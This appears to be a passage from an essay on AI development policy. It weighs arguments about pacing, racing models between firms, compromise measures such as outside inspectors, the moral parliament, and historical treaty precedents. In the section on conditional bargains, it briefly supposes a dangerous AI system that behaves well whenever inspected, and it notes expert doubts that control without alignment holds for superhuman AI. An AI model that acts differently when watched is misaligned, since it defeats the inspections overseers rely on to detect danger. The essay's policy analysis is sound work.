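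The argument doesn't require failure to be certain. Suppose that without a safety measure AI would fail early and kill 10,000 people, while with the measure any failure would come later and kill a million. The measure is then worth having only if it has a more than 99% chance of preventing the later failure altogether. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne think such reliability is out of reach because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and control gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. They add that even if AI's power to protect people grew as fast as its power to harm them, the balance would fluctuate, and a single bad moment would be enough for disaster.

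One weakness of the argument is that it counts only the first failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate this problem themselves with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If someone can save only the village, doing so makes the first attack larger, because the town is now attacked first. Saving the village is still plainly right, because it reduces the total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000.

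An early AI failure is better than a late one only if it prevents the late one, as a broken ankle prevents a later fall by ending the climb. One reply is that the AI case is less certain than the terrorist's plan, and that an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one. That does happen to some extent. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, but companies have kept building stronger models.

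The premise that failures get worse also has a limit. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne concede in a footnote that once a fall is high enough to kill, extra height makes it no worse, though they think AI could do worse than kill everyone. If developing AI at full speed is likely to end in extinction, safety measures can't make the outcome much worse.

The argument also works only against measures that keep the climb going. Chalk helps the climber up, but a pause leaves her at four feet, and a ban brings her down. So the argument is a serious objection to pacing if pacing mainly prevents the small accidents that would have made people stop. It's no objection to a halt, and Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne say the argument's consequences could include a ban on certain kinds of AI research.

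### When rivals keep going

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies why two firms may not stop even when both want to.

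In their main model, all the danger is step hazard. It depends only on how far the leading firm has gone, and it ends when both firms stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster ends both firms' profits, so each firm weighs its gain from going further against the chance of losing all its profits.

One of their examples shows how much competition can matter. Two equal firms split a market that grows by about 35% with each year of progress, and a firm a year ahead gets 73% of it. The danger starts at a rate of 20% a year and grows by about half each year. Their formulas give these results.

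| What the firms do | How far the technology goes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both bind themselves to stop together at the best moment for both | 1.0 years | 22% |
| One stops at the start, and the other carries on alone | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Both race, each seeing at once if the other stops | up to 3.5 years | up to 78% |

Two firms that can't bind each other go further because each gains customers by edging ahead, though neither gains any if both do it. In this example, one company's stopping cuts the highest possible chance of disaster from 78% to 44% even if its rival continues (second row), because the remaining firm has less to gain from widening a lead it already has. This counts against the common argument that stopping achieves nothing if rivals continue. It also gives some support to Häggström, who thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance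 to delay it, whatever its rivals do.

The example gives only limited support because it has just two firms. If one of three equal firms stopped, the other two could still race each other. The AI Futures Project's figures give a rough limit on the delay if one country stopped alone. If American companies stopped and China took about a year to catch up, the world's most advanced systems would stop improving for about a year. After that, they would improve at whatever speed China chose.

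Amodei justifies staying near the front by arguing that a leading company can draw others toward better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that such a company also draws others into the race to superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still set an example from second place.

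Firms may also take time to notice that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh examine this delay in a second example, where the danger is already so high that each firm would gladly stop if the other did. They assume that a disaster would arrive after one year on average if the race continued. Their formulas give these values to a firm, in years of its current profits.

| What happens | Value to the firm |
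|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| It stops first, and the rival notices after two years on average and stops too | 3.2 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| It stops, and the rival never does | 0.7 |

If each firm is sure that the other would respond to a stop by stopping too, stopping first is worth it even if the other firm is slow to learn of it. But a firm may suspect that its rival would race no matter what. In that case, if news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive, the firm should stop first only if it puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop above about 17%. Between 9% and 17%, the firms might still stop together at an agreed time, or they might race. Below 9%, they always race until disaster. These thresholds are low because racing is worth so little in the example, and they would be higher if the danger were smaller.

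Better monitoring can make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose two firms each think there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes between about 2.3 and 4 years to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each would rather keep racing for a while to see whether the other has really stopped. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside every company would shorten this delay, but in this example, shortening it only partway could be worse than not shortening it at all.

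Fudenberg and Koh also consider state hazard, which is danger that continues after everyone has stopped. Firms then gain less from stopping, because they will have to live with the danger anyway. Danger that is severe but no longer growing doesn't restrain them at all, and raising the danger by the same amount at every stage makes them race for longer. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It suggests that firms that delay an agreement until their systems are already dangerous will have less reason to stop than they do now.

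## Compromise as agreement between people who disagree

Two firms that both know AI is dangerous may still fail to stop together. A law to slow them down also needs votes from people who don't think AI is dangerous. This suggests that the middle position could be defended even if it isn't true or best, because people with different beliefs may be able to accept it. One legislator may think a 90-day waiting period is far too short and another may think it's pointless, but both may vote for it because neither expects to get anything better.

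### Splitting the difference or sharing a measure

When two sides split the difference, each gives up about half of what it wanted. They can also look for a measure that each side wants for its own reasons. Suppose one party fears AI and the other doesn't. The table uses invented numbers to show what each thinks two policies are worth compared with doing nothing.

| Policy | Worried party | Unworried party |
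|---|---|---|
| One-year halt | +10 | −12 |
| Outside inspectors | +6 | +3 |

If a six-month halt has half the value of a full halt for each party, it gives the worried party 5 and the unworried party −6. Inspectors give them 6 and 3, so both do better than under the six-month compromise. The parties still disagree about AI, but the worried party wants inspectors because they may find signs of danger, and the unworried party wants them because they catch ordinary security holes and reassure customers.

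The result depends on the numbers. If the inspectors were worth only 2 to the worried party, it would prefer the six-month halt. Even with the numbers in the table, it would still prefer a year-long halt to the inspectors, so it can vote for the inspectors and keep campaigning for a halt.

Another way for people who disagree about a probability to reach agreement is to make a measure conditional. Suppose the law also imposes the one-year halt if inspectors find certain evidence of danger. The unworried party puts the chance of that at 2%, so it expects to lose 0.02 × 12 = 0.24. The worried party puts it at 90% and expects to gain 0.9 × 10 = 9. The further apart their estimates are, the easier this bargain becomes. But both parties have to agree beforehand on what counts as evidence, and the bargain fails if a dangerous system behaves well whenever anyone inspects it.

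Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the 2021 report on power-seeking AI and now works at Anthropic, supports something similar. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), where he speaks only for himself, he calls it "building the brakes". People would prepare the means to restrain AI and use them if stronger evidence showed that safety required it.

### What the two sides already agree on

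Some real AI policy proposals resemble the inspectors. Three of Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation are risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or organizations they license would test the models. Evaluators inside each company would check that its safeguards work as described. Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project, "We support all three of these," although the group wants the pause that Amodei calls infeasible and undesirable.

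Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how to restrict the speed of AI development. Amodei wants government to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, while the AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

Agreement between these two isn't very surprising, since both think AI could cause a catastrophe. It's more surprising that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support much of the list, because they are computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) then set out what Narayanan and Kapoor agree on with three members of the AI Futures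 Project. Both sides want AI developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine the systems, and governments to protect whistleblowers and hire technical experts. They also agree that nobody should let current AI systems control things like data centres or nuclear weapons.

Their reasons differ. All of them think a rapid rise in AI capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret. The AI Futures members think automated AI research could cause such a rise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to run into other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, but they still want the information published because governments may need it for oversight, however much AI changes the world.

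The two groups agree less about AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI systems without solving alignment. The AI Futures Project members agree about weaker systems but expect control without alignment to fail as AI becomes superhuman. So the measures both groups support cover the years before most of the danger that worries the AI Futures Project would arise.

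### Policies for either future

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they prefer shared measures to a midpoint. They write that compromise between their view and the fear of superintelligence "is unlikely to work", because some measures reduce one danger by increasing the other. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help people contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates power in a few companies. Releasing models openly spreads that power and helps people build defences, but it might release a system that nobody can control. A government that partly restricted AI could end up with both problems.

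They don't think expected value can settle the matter, because they see no sound basis for putting probabilities on AI catastrophe. Instead, they want policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. (Robust decision making looks for similar policies.) They also want to avoid restrictions on freedom that people could reasonably reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor's general strategy is resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from unpredictable shocks. It includes protecting the free press, funding research on AI risks, building early-warning systems and requiring companies to report incidents. They call these "no regret" policies because these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. Other resilience measures, such as open models and competition between regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence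 harder to control. They recommend cautiously pursuing these as well, while staying ready to change course. Here they are no longer neutral between the two views but favour their own.

The AI Futures Project objected to this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), though it called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". It supports doing whatever helps on both views, but where they conflict, it wants governments to consider that AI may be the greatest challenge humanity has faced. It compares the dispute to one Tyler Cowen described in March 2020, between people who extrapolated the growth of the coronavirus and people who thought a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about. It also thinks the conflict is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because restrictions on the largest companies, or a treaty between countries, would reduce both the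 concentration of power and the danger of losing control of AI.

The name "no regret" can mislead, because it means only that a policy is never worse than doing nothing. Suppose the town below the old dam can get free sandbags that would save 50 of the 500 houses if the dam failed. Nobody objects to them, and the town is never worse off for having them. But if the dam is weak and the council does nothing else, the town loses 450 houses. A new dam costing as much as 60 houses would have saved them all, so the regret, in the sense used for minimax regret, is 390 houses. The sandbags are worth having, but they're a poor substitute for the new dam if there's a serious chance that the old one will fail.

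In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against looking for a middle belief. They think combining claims from each worldview may produce an inconsistent mixture, and that if their own worldview is wrong, it is probably wrong altogether rather than slightly. They care more about finding policies that both sides support. They add that even these easier measures will be hard to pass, and that if nobody can pass them, there's little hope for the radical ones.

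### The moral parliament

Some of the disagreement is about values, and a single person can be torn between values too. The "moral parliament" that Bostrom mentioned in defence of his timing models is meant for this situation. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Someone unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it seems. The delegates bargain and then vote. They believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a large party has a reason to make concessions to a small one. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

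In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie she would enjoy most. She gives 30% to a theory that also counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts both, and 20% to a rule against eating pork. If she followed her most likely theory, she would eat the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would eat linguine with clams, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. They think her parliament would probably choose the lentil curry. The curry isn't halfway between the other two dishes, and few delegates would pick it first, but none of them strongly objects to it.

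Delegates can also trade votes on different issues. Suppose a person is equally drawn to a view that counts only people alive today and a view that gives great weight to future generations, and must decide on two policies.

| Policy | Present-people view | Future-generations view |
|---|---|---|
| Spend heavily on research into aging | +9 | −3 |
| Delay superintelligence for ten years | −4 | +10 |

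If half of each policy is worth half as much, meeting halfway on both gives the first view 2.5 and the second 3.5. Adopting both policies in full gives them 5 and 7. The best bargain therefore includes the whole of each policy, which lets each side get its way on the issue it cares about more. If the present-people view lost 12 from the delay instead of 4, its delegates would refuse this bargain. They might then accept a shorter delay, or something else in return.

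A trade needs more than one issue. If the delegates could vote only on the delay, they would have nothing to exchange, and the result would be a midpoint or a victory for one side. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that deciding issues one at a time misses trades that are better according to every theory, and that deciding everything at once is impractically complicated. Legislatures face the same problem. A bill that deals only with AI waiting periods leaves little room for a trade, but one that also covers medical research and data centres is harder to write and understand.

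The parliament also limits the influence of extreme claims. A theory that puts 10^16 future lives at stake can dominate an expected-value calculation even if it is unlikely to be true, but the number of lives does not give it more delegates.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is an improvement. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares bargaining with a form of expected value that adjusts the theories to a common scale, and leaves open which is better. Awkwardly, the best-known bargaining rule can treat splitting a charity budget between two causes as no better than tossing a coin to decide which one gets all of it. Most people who like to split their donations would disagree. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant) takes the appeal of splitting more seriously, and notes that philanthropists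 already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

### What can pass and what would work

People often defend a moderate law as the most that can pass. They may be right, but what can pass doesn't affect how large the danger is. If addressing the risk takes a three-year wait and Congress would vote for at most 90 days, then a 90-day wait is the best law available but still much too weak.

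Carlsmith separates these questions. He thinks a world able to start and stop AI development at will would probably delay superintelligence for several years. His doubts are mostly about what real governments can do. Countries can watch for large data centres, but research on better algorithms is much harder to detect. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developers paused, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half years. A treaty might slow this progress by cutting research, or automated research might speed it up.

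He concludes that a large coalition could probably enforce a pause for at least a few years, but is much more doubtful that it could do so for decades. He also expects the first few years to be the most valuable for safety research.

A treaty that lets development resume also has a problem with secrecy. A national regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to its competitors, but an international regulator would have staff from rival countries, and each government would expect the others to learn its secrets. Carlsmith also worries that enforcement could put too much power in one government or coalition, and that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. He thinks these drawbacks could sometimes outweigh the benefits of restraint, even while AI still poses a serious risk.

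Beliefs about what is feasible can also be self-fulfilling. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if the first country builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the first country should rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so the first country should probably hold back too. As with the two racing firms, each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a government that declares cooperation hopeless makes it less likely. The reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because it may then rush whatever the other does.

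Political will can also change quickly. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. Countries can do a great deal once they feel threatened, though an enemy army is easier to recognize as a threat than a future AI system.

A policy with a small chance of passing may still be worth working for. Suppose a campaign would raise the chance of a strong treaty from 1% to 6%, and the treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The campaign would then reduce the expected risk by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. If the same effort would raise the chance of a weak law from 40% to 80%, and the law would cut the risk by 2 points, it would reduce the expected risk by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points. The treaty is therefore slightly the better cause, even though the weak law is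 far more likely to pass.

### Whether a middle path can last

Another objection is that some middle policies could pass but wouldn't last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the alternatives to letting AI systems take charge of the world are either worse or "severely unstable", except for not building superintelligence at all. One alternative he criticizes comes from Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, who wants people to stay in control by using well-behaved AI systems to monitor and stay ahead of the others. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

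Mowshowitz's objection is strongest against a permanent arrangement in which people live alongside superintelligence and still make the decisions. It has less force against a delay before superintelligence exists, because a delay can be useful even if it is temporary. A treaty that collapses after three years still provides three years of delay. Whether that helps depends on how people use the time and how fast development goes afterwards. Carlsmith therefore prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability over a single pause after which the race resumes.

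### Where first steps lead

Supporters of a weak law often hope that it will lead to stronger ones, as the Montreal Protocol did. In 1987 it required rich countries only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty provided for regular reviews of the evidence, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase the chemicals out by 2000. Two years later they brought the date forward to 1996. By then, chemical companies that had invested in substitutes had a commercial reason to support stricter limits.

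The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty barred the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but let them continue underground. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, the public's main worry, and so probably weakened demand for a complete ban. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments didn't finish negotiating a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it still hasn't come into force.

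A first step without a way to check compliance can also fail to lead to further steps. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union then ran a huge secret weapons program for years. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001.

Asking for more at the start has its own risks. Narayanan and Kapoor say that California's 2024 AI safety bill united companies protecting their interests with scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority on the basis of arguments they found unconvincing. The governor vetoed the bill, though California passed a narrower transparency law a year later.

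These few cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a first step is more likely to lead to others if it produces new evidence or gives powerful groups a reason to want more. Embedded evaluators can produce such evidence, because they may find problems that the public would otherwise never hear about. There are early signs of progress. Amodei reports that after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry. A law that prevented only small, visible cyberattacks might be more like the 1963 treaty, because it would remove the incidents that alarm people and leave the danger from more capable systems in place.

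People who want fast development have the opposite fear, that a first step will lead too far. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a brief pause could become an indefinite ban, and cites restrictions on engineering human genomes that governments may never lift. In a 2023 interview, Bostrom said that people should be somewhat more worried about AI than they were, but feared that public concern would overshoot. He compared that concern to "a big wrecking ball" that nobody can control precisely.

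Mowshowitz (2023), in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, shares the worry but thinks never building advanced AI would be far less tragic than everyone dying. He would therefore still swing the wrecking ball if people had no better tool. He also quotes Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, predicting that society will both overreact and underreact, taking dramatic actions that don't help much while neglecting simple ones that would. If Miles is right, moderate public concern wouldn't reliably produce moderate policies, or good ones.
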